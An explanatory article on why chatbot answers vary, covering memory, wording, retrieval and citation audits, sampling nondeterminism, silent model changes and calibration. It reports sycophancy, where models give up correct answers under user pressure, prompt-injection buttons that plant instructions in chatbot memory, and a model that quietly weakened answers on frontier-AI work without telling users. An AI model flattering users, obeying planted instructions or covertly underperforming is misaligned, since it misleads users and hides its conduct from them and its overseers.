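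Users can delete memory entries, but the deletion may not last. According to CJR, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology found in 2025 that chatbots could sometimes bring back deleted memories. Entries may also not come from the user, since a web page can plant an instruction to remember something.

### Long conversations

An answer can also change within a single conversation, as text accumulates. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models to choose between two positions, gave them a task that filled the context, and then asked again. They use "belief" to mean only the position a model states.

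After ten rounds of debating moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. When the other model set out to persuade GPT-5 by giving it information, the figure rose to 72.7%. In a different task, the models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, without debating anyone. Grok 4 then changed 27.2% of its positions on political questions and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. When the models searched the web for material themselves, the changes were smaller, between 1.7% and 10.8%.

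The debates were about questions on which a firm answer is hard to defend. The safety questions, for instance, were requests that one model accepted and another refused. A model that is close to undecided may switch for trivial reasons, and one that hears a good argument about a moral dilemma may be right to change its view. The figures are weak evidence of whether a long chat would change a model's answer about a settled fact such as the boiling point of water.

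Earlier messages in a conversation matter more for someone who reads only the last answer. If a user argues for a position for an hour and the chatbot finally agrees, a screenshot of the agreement looks like an independent opinion, even though the user's own arguments may have produced it. Starting a new conversation removes the earlier messages, but information from them may remain in the chatbot's memory.

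### The wording of the question

Users control the question more directly than any other part of the context, and small changes to its wording can greatly affect the answer. The standard example from earlier models is the phrase "Let's think step by step", which more than quadrupled one model's score on arithmetic problems even though it added no facts and only changed how the answer began.

More worryingly, a user's stated opinion can change the model's answer. In research reviewed by Jain and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues found that models often gave up correct answers to factual questions when the user replied "Are you sure?" Fanous and colleagues later found that models agreed with the user more often when the original question included the user's opinion than when the user objected after the answer. Models also agree more readily with a belief introduced by "I believe" than with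 the same belief attributed to somebody else.

A "yes" is therefore weaker evidence when the user has made clear that they want one. In the invented example from the first section, the model said "yes" to 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, a factor of 4.5. Suppose that asking "I'm fairly sure this is true, isn't it?" raises those rates to 95% and 50%. The factor falls to 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, and a reader who thought the claim 50% likely before asking should now think it 66% likely instead of 82%.

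Now suppose that the user says they doubt the claim, and that this lowers the rates to 75% and 8%. A "yes" then multiplies the odds by about 9.4 and raises the same reader's confidence to 90%. It is stronger evidence because the model now answers "yes" less readily. Someone checking a belief can therefore ask again in a new conversation, as if they held the opposite view. If the chatbot agrees with the view they express both times, its answers mostly reflect their phrasing.

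A question can lead a model toward an answer without stating an opinion. "Why can't I change the amount of reasoning through the API?" implies that the setting doesn't exist, and a model may explain the supposed limitation instead of correcting the assumption. "How do I change it?" implies that the setting does exist. A difference this small between the two colleagues' questions could have changed an answer that was already uncertain.

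Rewording a question without changing its meaning or assumptions seems less dangerous, at least for overall rates. Pulipaka and colleagues paraphrased the questions in PersistBench and found much the same pattern of failures. Individual answers could still change without affecting the overall pattern, because an answer that goes from right to wrong can offset another that goes from wrong to right.

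Wording can also affect later conversations through memory. Dash and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I really need to quit smoking cannabis". The user could instead ask "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?", which requests the same advice without revealing anything about them to ChatGPT. The researchers trained models to suggest such rewordings, and report that over 94% of the rewordings avoided linking the user to the sensitive information. The drawback is that ChatGPT can't take the user's situation into account in later conversations, where doing so might have helped.

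### When a different answer is right

Some questions need an answer specific to the user. OpenAI gives the example of a photographer who asks what to buy to control an underwater flash. Without memory, ChatGPT produced a long checklist and left the photographer to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it used details of the photographer's camera, housing and flashes to recommend a specific trigger, and warned that probably no single trigger would work fully with both kinds of flash. OpenAI chose the example to promote its product, but it does show how memory helps when the right answer depends on the equipment the user owns.

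To judge whether a stored fact should affect an answer, suppose the user had included it in the question. If a competent and honest expert would then answer differently, the chatbot should too. Someone with kidney disease who asks which painkiller to take should get a different answer from someone without it. People in Singapore and California should get different dinner suggestions. But if someone in California gets suggestions for Singapore because they were there last month, the chatbot has mistakenly used an outdated fact.

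By the same test, the spread of answers about companies in the experiment with 800 users may be harmless or even welcome. There is no correct list of five companies, and it would be strange if nearly everyone's list included Tesla. The medical question had one correct option whoever was asking, so at least three of the four options users received were wrong. The Reddit stories are closer to the medical question, because a student's past questions about coursework and recipes don't make treating a friend badly any more acceptable.

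Help Net Security's *LLMs change their answers based on who's asking* reports a study in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put a short user biography before multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions. All three models they tested, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B, were less accurate when the biography suggested little formal education, and accuracy fell most when the user was also not a native English speaker. Claude declined to answer a question about nuclear bombs for a less educated Russian user, but answered it correctly for a highly educated one. Simpler language might have helped some of these users, but the models gave them more wrong answers, which they may have been the least able to spot. These models are old, and the result may not hold for current ones.

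Political explanations are harder to classify. A user who asks for a conservative perspective should get one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that ChatGPT should start from the middle and let users push it a long way in either direction. But a student who asks about taxes might get an explanation fitted to views that the model inferred from earlier chats. The student did not ask for this and has no reason to suspect that a classmate would get a different explanation.

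The right answer to the colleagues' question about the API depends partly on who is asking. The setting exists regardless, but if ChatGPT had remembered that one colleague was using an older model without it, "no" could have been right for that person. Forwarding that answer to someone with a newer model would have misled them.

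## Web pages and documents the system reads before answering

A forwarded answer is easier to check if it comes with links. Many chatbots can now supply them because they retrieve web pages or documents before answering.

In retrieval, the model first decides whether to search. If it does, it writes a query, which may differ a good deal from the user's question. A search engine ranks the matching pages, and the software copies extracts from the top ones into the context, since whole pages would fill too much of it. The model then writes an answer, and either the model or a separate program attaches citations. Some systems search more than once, basing new queries on the first results. The user normally sees only the answer and its links.

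### What goes wrong at each step

Many examples of failure come from BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), in which journalists at public broadcasters asked four chatbots news questions in May and June 2025. The journalists could not see the chatbots' search queries or the extracts they retrieved, so identifying which step caused a given error is partly guesswork.

A model that doesn't search answers from its weights, which may be out of date. More than five weeks after Pope Francis died, the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Gemini who the Pope was. Gemini named Francis and gave no link. It probably hadn't searched, since almost any recent page about the Pope would have shown that Francis was dead.

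The system's search query can also miss the subject of the question. The Flemish broadcaster VRT asked Perplexity about the name change to "Gulf of America" and told it to use VRT's reports where possible. Perplexity listed nine VRT pages, including articles on first-class train seats and a 2012 mumps outbreak. A query that contained the broadcaster's name but little about the gulf would explain these results.

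Search engines rank pages largely by how well they match the query, and a page that matches well can be old or unreliable. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. When a Georgian broadcaster asked why eastern Germans vote for the AfD, a far-right party, ChatGPT relied on a Reddit discussion. Some good pages may never be ranked because their publishers block the software that collects them. Wikipedia accounted for 58% of the 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers to Radio-Canada, possibly because several Canadian media companies are suing OpenAI over copyright.

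An extract can lose the context it had on the page. Perplexity presented as fact a satirical columnist's remark about arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla, perhaps because nothing in the extract marked it as satire. Extracts from different days can also contradict one another. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of the answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which news reports kept revising.

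A model can misreport a source even when the right extract is in its context. Gemini told the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to "fentanyl-related items", but according to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. Perplexity found nothing on another broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had significant errors in the quotation.

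Citations may point to the wrong source. Gemini credited Radio France with a passage but linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of it. For one question from the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, Perplexity listed 19 links but referred to only three of them in its answer.

### Three questions about a citation

A reader can ask whether a cited page exists, whether it supports the sentence that cites it, and whether the model used it to produce that sentence. Opening the link usually answers the first question, and reading the page answers the second, which concerns citation accuracy.

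The third question is whether the answer actually came from the cited page, which is called citation faithfulness. Readers can't settle this by reading the page. A model may already have the fact in its weights, or take it from a different page, and then cite a page that happens to agree. Suppose a chatbot recommends a hotel because of a blog post the hotel paid for, but cites a newspaper review that also praises the hotel. The review exists and supports the recommendation, but the recommendation came from the blog post.

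The second question matters most to someone who only wants to know whether a claim is true. If the page is reliable and supports the claim, it makes little difference how the model arrived at the claim. The third question matters to someone who wants to know why the chatbot gave this answer, perhaps because they suspect that a company has influenced it.

### Removing text to see what mattered

*ContextCite* (2024), by Benjamin Cohen-Wang, Harshay Shah and colleagues, offers a way to test the third question. The method divides the context into parts, such as sentences, and keeps the model's answer fixed. It then removes a random selection of the parts and computes how probable the same answer would have been with what remains. After a few dozen to a few hundred repetitions with different selections, it fits an equation to the results:

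log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here p is the probability of the original answer, and each v is 1 if the method kept that part and 0 if it removed it. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, so multiplying the odds by some factor adds a fixed amount to it. Each weight w is the score of one part. A large positive score means the answer becomes much less probable without that part, and a negative score means the part made the answer less probable. The method fits the weights with LASSO, which sets small ones to zero, because most answers depend on only a few parts of a long context.

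An invented example shows why the method removes several parts at once. Suppose two retrieved pages both mention the API setting, and the answer "yes, it exists" has a probability of 90% if at least one of them is in the context and 20% if neither is. Removing either page alone doesn't change the probability, so a test that removed one page at a time would give both a score of zero. Random removal sometimes takes out both pages. The logarithm of the odds is 2.2 at 90% and −1.4 at 20%. It is always 2.2 when the first page is present, but averages (2.2 − 1.4)/2 = 0.4 when that page is missing, because the second page is there half the time. Each page therefore gets a score of about 1.8, before LASSO shrinks the scores slightly.

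Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked the scores by removing the highest-scoring parts and measuring how far the probability of the answer fell. It fell further than when they removed parts chosen by simpler methods, such as similarity to the answer. They ran these tests on small open models, including Llama 3 8B.

A part of the context with a high score influenced the answer but may still be false. A page can support a sentence and still score low, because a model with the fact stored in its weights will give much the same answer without the page. Ordinary readers can't run the test on a commercial chatbot, because it requires the full context and the probability of the answer, and companies seldom provide either. They can ask the question again with web search turned off, but one new answer may differ by chance.

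### What audits of news answers found

The BBC/EBU study is still the largest audit of this kind with human judges. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, rated 2,709 answers to 30 common questions put to the free versions of four chatbots. They rated the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, slant, and the separation of opinion from fact. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and some problem, large or small, in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20%.

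| Free version, May–June 2025 | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini (2.5 Flash) | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot (default model) | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity (default model) | 30% | 15% |

The chatbots had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, between 18% and 22%, so Gemini's poor result comes mostly from its sourcing. 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page, and 54% included a credit such as "according to RTVE" without a link that confirmed it.

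The broadcasters began each question with a request to use their own reports where possible, which may have contributed to the false credits. BBC/EBU suggest that Gemini may have responded by inserting the broadcaster's name, so users who make no such request might get fewer of them. The judges also worked for organizations with a stake in the result, since BBC/EBU ask for more control over how chatbots use their journalism. They were well placed to notice distortions of their own reports, but may also have marked them harshly.

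The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. The first round used paid versions of three of the four products and the second used free ones, so better subscriptions can't explain the improvement. Both samples were small (362 and 237 answers).

The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, was still citing these figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The figures are for models that are now well out of date, and newer audits have used different methods.

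The most recent study is Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which the British fact-checking charity published in October 2026. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, researchers put 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks from mid-July, which would make about 7,700 answers. TRT Haber does not give the model versions. The chatbots generally answered correctly and rejected well-known false claims, but many answers were incomplete or poorly sourced, and some used old figures.

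A correct source can lead to a wrong answer. Full Fact, for example, asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. On 4 August, Gemini took a total of 14,526 arrivals up to 1 August and subtracted the 2,316 that arrived in July to get 12,210. The subtraction is right, but the result includes the arrivals of 1 August. A reader who followed a link to the official statistics would have found 14,526 there and might not have noticed the extra day.

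Chatbots do worse when the web has little reliable material on a question. In February 2026 Full Fact began asking several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about false claims it was about to debunk, and asking again after its article came out. In five months it recorded 39 major errors, such as accepting an AI-generated picture of an aircraft window as real. These don't give an error rate, because Full Fact chose claims that were already misleading people and didn't give the total number of answers. Some wrong answers became right within days, often with a link to Full Fact's article, so new pages can correct an answer without changing the model's weights. Other errors persisted after the article appeared.

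The choice of sources is a separate problem. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports a study from May 2026 in which the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. In 35% of the answers about foreign policy, the chatbots cited state-controlled media, such as Russia's RT. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so these rates depend on that model's accuracy. A chatbot can reasonably cite RT as a primary source for what the Russian state tells its audience, but it makes a mistake when it presents RT's account of a battle as settled fact.

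Only one of the newer audits separates missing pages from pages that don't support the claim, and the evidence for it is weak. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude i Grok przyłapane na zmyślaniu* relays a Fox News report on a study by an American organization, Just Facts. Just Facts asked the paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok 100 questions each on topics such as abortion and immigration, worded to draw them into false claims. Of the 419 sources the chatbots cited, 104 (25%) did not exist and 77 (18%) did not support the claim. Just Facts accepted 46% of the citations, so it must have rejected about another tenth for other reasons.

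If the count of missing pages is right, retrieval probably produced few of those links. Software can't copy text from a page that never existed, although a publisher may have deleted some of the pages later. The models may instead have generated plausible addresses from their weights. None of these audits tested whether the models used the pages they cited.

### What citations do to readers' trust

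Citations can make an answer look better supported than it is. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people online and let each ask ten questions of their own. GPT-4 answered in at most three sentences. The researchers randomly showed participants no citations, one or five, and the citations were either relevant or taken at random from earlier participants' questions. Participants then rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

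The researchers found the relevant pages by searching Google for text from the finished answer. GPT-4 had never received those pages, so even the relevant citations failed the third question, and the participants had no way to tell.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. After adjustment for the participants' background, a citation raised trust by 0.39 points, but the increase was 0.27 points smaller if the citation was random. An irrelevant citation would therefore still raise trust by about 0.13 points compared with none.

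According to the paper's abstract, trust increased even when the citations were random, but the evidence for this is thin. The paper compares random citations with no citations only for answers whose citations the participants checked, and found no significant difference there. The analysis also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, so it probably makes all the differences look more certain than they are.

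Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10%. Checking meant holding the mouse over a citation's number to see its address, and an address alone can't show whether the page supports the answer. Those who checked gave lower ratings, but checking may not have been the cause, since people who already doubted an answer may have been more inclined to look. Discovering a random address apparently had no lasting effect, because the same people's ratings of later answers didn't fall significantly.

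### Text planted to sway answers

Companies that know chatbots read web pages have a reason to write pages for chatbots. Some of what they write is ordinary promotion. When Deutsche Welle asked Gemini what Nvidia was famous for, half of the sources it cited were Nvidia's own pages, and its answer praised the company's graphics cards in terms the cited page didn't support.

A web page, email or document that a user asks a chatbot to summarize may contain instructions addressed to the model. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it works when the model follows the instructions as if the user had given them.

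In February 2026 Microsoft reported that some companies were trying to influence chatbots' memory through website buttons that offered to summarize the page with AI. Clicking one opened the visitor's own chatbot with a prompt already filled in. Besides the request for a summary, the prompt contained an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Microsoft found over 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products.

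This is harder to defend against than an instruction inside a web page, because the request reaches the model as the user's own message and so has a user's authority under rules like OpenAI's. A planted memory is also harder to trace than a retrieved page, because an answer weeks later may recommend the company with no link to the page where the instruction came from.

Microsoft counted attempts but gives no success rate. It reports that their effect varied between chatbots and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce the behaviour in its own Copilot. Microsoft sells both security software and a chatbot, so it has reasons to stress both the threat and its protections.

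Pulipaka and colleagues' results on stored beliefs are indirect evidence that a planted memory could affect a chatbot's answers if the chatbot saved it. However, the memories in that study described what users believed, not which company to recommend.

The evidence is more direct for text in retrieved pages. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied ContextCite to contexts containing planted text that had changed a model's answer, and the planted text usually ranked among the most influential parts. Such attacks can therefore work, at least on small open models, but this doesn't show how often they succeed against a commercial chatbot with defences.

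False pages can also mislead a chatbot even if they contain no instructions. Full Fact asked chatbots whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities. One Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports, but added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

Microsoft advises users to delete memories they don't recognize, and to ask the chatbot to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. The references are useful, but the explanation may leave out the planted text.

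### What the reader gains

Despite these faults, retrieval lets readers check a source other than the chatbot. The number of answers without a link to a specific page fell from 25 in the BBC's first test to one in its second. Links let readers find errors they could not see from the answer alone, such as the date on the Oxford vaccine story.

Most people seem not to click the links in chatbot answers. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey found that 4% of respondents in 27 markets always or often click from chatbots to the original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. The 4% is a share of all respondents, many of whom don't use chatbots for news, so it understates how often users click. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that one in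 four ChatGPT users say they click through.

A reader who opens the page still depends on the chatbot to choose it. As with Grok's instruction about Musk, contrary evidence may be missing. The simplest protection is a separate search. The choice of page matters less for a narrow factual question with an authoritative source. A programmer who finds `reasoning_effort` in OpenAI's documentation doesn't need to know whether ChatGPT used that page, or what else was in its context.

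## Why the same question gets different answers on different occasions

Even if the two colleagues in March 2026 had sent ChatGPT the same context, including every stored fact and retrieved page, they could still have received opposite answers.

### Temperature

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the random draw of each token favours the likeliest ones. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At any other temperature T above zero, it raises each probability p to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

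new probability of a word = p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all words)

In this invented example, only three words can begin the answer to the colleagues' question:

| Temperature | "No" | "Yes" | "It" (as in "It depends") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.5% | 32.2% | 26.3% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 11.2% | 2.2% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At a temperature of 0.5, for instance, the power is 2, so the software squares probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to get 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. These add up to 0.38, so the most likely word's probability rises from 50% to 0.25/0.38, or 65.8%. The formula doesn't work at a temperature of zero, where the software takes the most likely word.

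At a temperature of 1, two people who ask this question have a 30% chance of getting one "No" and one "Yes" (2 × 0.5 × 0.3). At 0.25, the chance is 19%. A lower temperature therefore makes answers more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. In this example, "Yes" was the better start to an answer about the API setting, and it becomes rarer as the temperature falls.

Anthropic's API documentation gives a default temperature of 1.0 and recommends values near zero for analytical and multiple-choice questions. Chatbot apps generally don't let users change the temperature. Some developers can also fix the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, so that the software makes the same sequence of random draws each time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this removes only the randomness of sampling.

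### Rounding and other people's requests

According to Anthropic's documentation, results "will not be fully deterministic" even at a temperature of zero, where there is no random draw. The remaining variation comes from how computers add numbers.

The computers that run language models store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. A computer that keeps only three digits would round 1,230 + 4 to 1,230, and adding another 4 would give 1,230 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would round 1,230 + 8 to 1,240. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which a computer added eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The exact total was zero, but the computer produced 102 different totals.

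Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same large calculation 1,000 times on one graphics chip and got results identical to the last digit. It argues that changes in the order of calculations mostly don't come from the commonly cited cause, which is that the chip does many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable sequence.

According to the Lab, the main cause is the varying size of the batches in which a company's server processes requests from many users. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the software divides up the additions differently for small and large batches to use the chips efficiently. Other people's requests can therefore change the rounding in the calculations behind a user's answer, although none of their text enters that user's context.

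The Lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

Both birthplaces are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. Rounding can change a choice directly only when the two most likely tokens are almost tied, so it would not turn the 50% "No" in the table into a "Yes". But when a model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering, near-ties can occur at many points, and one of them may lead to a different conclusion. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) cites research that found that final answers and computer code, as well as wording, varied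 at temperature zero.

The Lab also wrote software that keeps the order of additions the same whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. But this software is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the usual software and 42 seconds with the faster of the Lab's two versions. The Lab had not put much effort into speeding it up, so the difference could shrink.

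### New models under old names

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two models then behind ChatGPT. They asked each version whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime; 500 were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

The June version of GPT-4 was not necessarily worse at arithmetic than the March version. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the March version's answers averaged 638 characters, while the June version usually skipped the steps and wrote about four. The June version also called almost every number composite, meaning not prime. It recognized only about 12 of the 500 primes and got about half the answers right overall, but it would have scored nearly perfectly on a test with no primes.

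Chance can't explain changes this large. On another arithmetic task, 67.6% of GPT-4's final answers differed between March and June. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that when Chen and colleagues compared a single version with itself, the answers differed at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. The same paper cites a newer study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

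OpenAI's release notes list five such changes for March 2026, the month the colleagues asked their questions. On 11 March, OpenAI withdrew the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT and moved existing conversations to newer models. Five days later it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" but kept the model's name. If the colleagues asked on different days, they may have been using different weights.

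A provider can also change a model's settings without changing the label users see. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time for two of the options in GPT-5.2 Thinking and, by mistake, for the Extended option as well. Until OpenAI corrected this on 4 February, people who chose Extended got less reasoning than before.

Some model updates last only days. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too agreeable. A reader of an answer from that week would need its date to know that it came from the withdrawn version.

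### Which model answered

ChatGPT can also switch models within a conversation. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI was testing a system that sends messages on sensitive and emotional topics to a different model (quoted in Willison, 2025). The system decides message by message, so two consecutive answers can come from different models.

By October 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the choice of model also depended on the user's subscription and how much they had already used it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes similar substitutions for safety reasons. Some examples from the two documents:

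| What the user selects | What can answer |
|---|---|
| Instant in ChatGPT, on a paid plan with GPT-6 | GPT-6 Sol |
| Instant in ChatGPT, on the Free or Go plan | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| GPT-6 Pro in ChatGPT, on the $200 plan | GPT-6 Astra, or GPT-5.6 Thinking after the user reaches a weekly limit |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5, or Opus 5 or Opus 4.8 if a safety check flags the request |

Organizations add their own settings. ChatGPT Business can add reasoning automatically while the user's menu still shows Instant, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*. On the Enterprise plan, an administrator can set the automatic option to use a smaller reasoning model. These arrangements also go out of date quickly. Releasebot lists new GPT-6.2 models in OpenAI's API from 18 November 2026.

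Anthropic's safety checks cover everything the model receives, including memory, files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause a switch to a less capable model. For example, a retrieved page about hacking techniques might change which model answers a question about computer security. Anthropic displays a notice and labels the answer with the model that wrote it, and the menu then stays on the less capable model for the rest of the conversation. Someone who reads only a pasted copy of the answer won't see the notice or the label.

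When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its system card, the technical document that accompanies a model, described a policy for requests about developing frontier language models. Willison reported that Claude would "limit effectiveness" on these requests without telling the user. A programmer could therefore have mistaken a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model could do. After an outcry, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", apologized and promised to make the limits visible.

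There is weaker evidence of a hidden model switch in ChatGPT. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users reported in August 2026 that ChatGPT labelled the model GPT-5.6 Sol while technical data showed GPT-5.5 mini. Nobody independent appears to have verified this. The person who wrote the closing reply, apparently an OpenAI employee, did not confirm that the label was wrong, but said that OpenAI may temporarily limit access to some models because of "account activity", even for paying users, and declined to give details of its checks.

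### Asking twenty times

One answer can't show how much chance contributed to it. Suppose that someone asks the same question in 20 new conversations, and 14 of the answers are A. The observed rate is 70%, but another 20 runs might give 11 or 17. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. If p is the observed rate, n the number of runs and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

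[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.7 and n = 20, this gives (0.796 ± 0.223)/1.192, or about 48% to 85%. So the model could answer A in a large majority of runs or in slightly fewer than half. If 140 of 200 answers were A, the interval would narrow to 63% to 76%. Even if all 20 answers were A, the lower limit would be 84%, so the model might still give a different answer about one time in six.

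The two colleagues could have used this method to find out why their answers differed. If each had asked 20 times and got "no" about 14 times, chance would have been enough to explain the disagreement, since two answers at that rate differ 42% of the time. If one had got 14 noes and the other three, the intervals would have been 48% to 85% and 5% to 36%. These don't overlap, so something besides chance probably differed, such as memory, wording or the model version.

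The calculation is valid only if the runs are independent and come from the same system, and both conditions can fail with a chatbot. If the chatbot's memory stores something from the first few conversations, the later ones start with a different context. If the user reaches a usage limit after ten questions, the last ten answers may come from another model, and the 70% would then describe a mixture of the two models.

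Even a careful count of answers over repeated runs measures consistency under only one hidden context. It leaves out the differences between users that Wang and colleagues found in their experiment with 800 accounts. It also doesn't measure accuracy, although agreement between runs can be some guide to how confident a model is. GPT-4's June 2023 version would probably have called most primes composite in nearly all of 20 runs, and more runs would have given a more precise estimate of how often it gave that wrong answer.

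### Fixed versions and open weights

Developers who use an API can often request a dated version of a model, as Chen and colleagues did, instead of a general name that the company may later assign to a newer version. This rules out silent updates to the weights for as long as the company offers that version. Anthropic's API also doesn't switch to another model unless the developer has set this up. But sampling and batch size can change the answer, and the company may add instructions that the developer can't see.

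With open weights, which anyone can download, researchers can keep a copy of the model that no company can update or withdraw. They can also choose the whole context, the temperature and the seed. With software like the Lab's, they can reproduce an answer word for word if they also keep the same type of chip and software versions, since changing either can alter the rounding.

This makes an experiment repeatable, but the model's answers can still be wrong, and results from an open model may not apply to a commercial chatbot. The colleagues could not have recreated their ChatGPT exchanges with either method, because OpenAI doesn't release the weights of its main ChatGPT models, and a dated version in the API lacks the app's own prompt, memory and routing.

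## How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy

ChatGPT told one of the two colleagues "no" without expressing any doubt. A reader who can't reproduce an answer might still want to know how likely it is to be right. Three signals could help: the probability the model assigns to its words, the agreement between repeated answers, and the confidence the model states when asked.

### Three signals of confidence

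In the invented example with three possible first words, the model gave "No" a probability of 50%. A user who received that answer would have seen the same word if the probability had been 99%. Chatbot apps generally don't display these probabilities, and *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial APIs often withhold them from developers too. Researchers can compute them for models with open weights.

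Token probabilities are also hard to interpret. They apply to words, so two correct wordings of the same answer, such as "Queens, New York" and "New York City", split the probability between them. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the final token may have a probability close to 1 simply because the reasoning has already stated the answer. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Once a model had written that the answer should be C, its probability for C was a biased estimate of the chance that C was right.

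Anyone can check whether a model's answers agree by asking the same question again in new conversations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes asking a widely used chatbot for the title of one researcher's dissertation and getting three different answers, all wrong. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats such conflicts as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Agreement is weaker evidence that the model has that knowledge, because a model can repeat a mistake. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time, although the correct answer is 1.

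Any user can also ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. The model generates "90%" the way it generates the rest of its text, so the number does not come from an internal measurement, and it may depend on how the user asked. Most recent tests use stated confidence because it works with every model.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. Of all the answers it gives at 80%, four in five should be right. Researchers often measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

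ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The Brier score needs no groups. It compares each answer's confidence with the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Zero is the best possible value of both.

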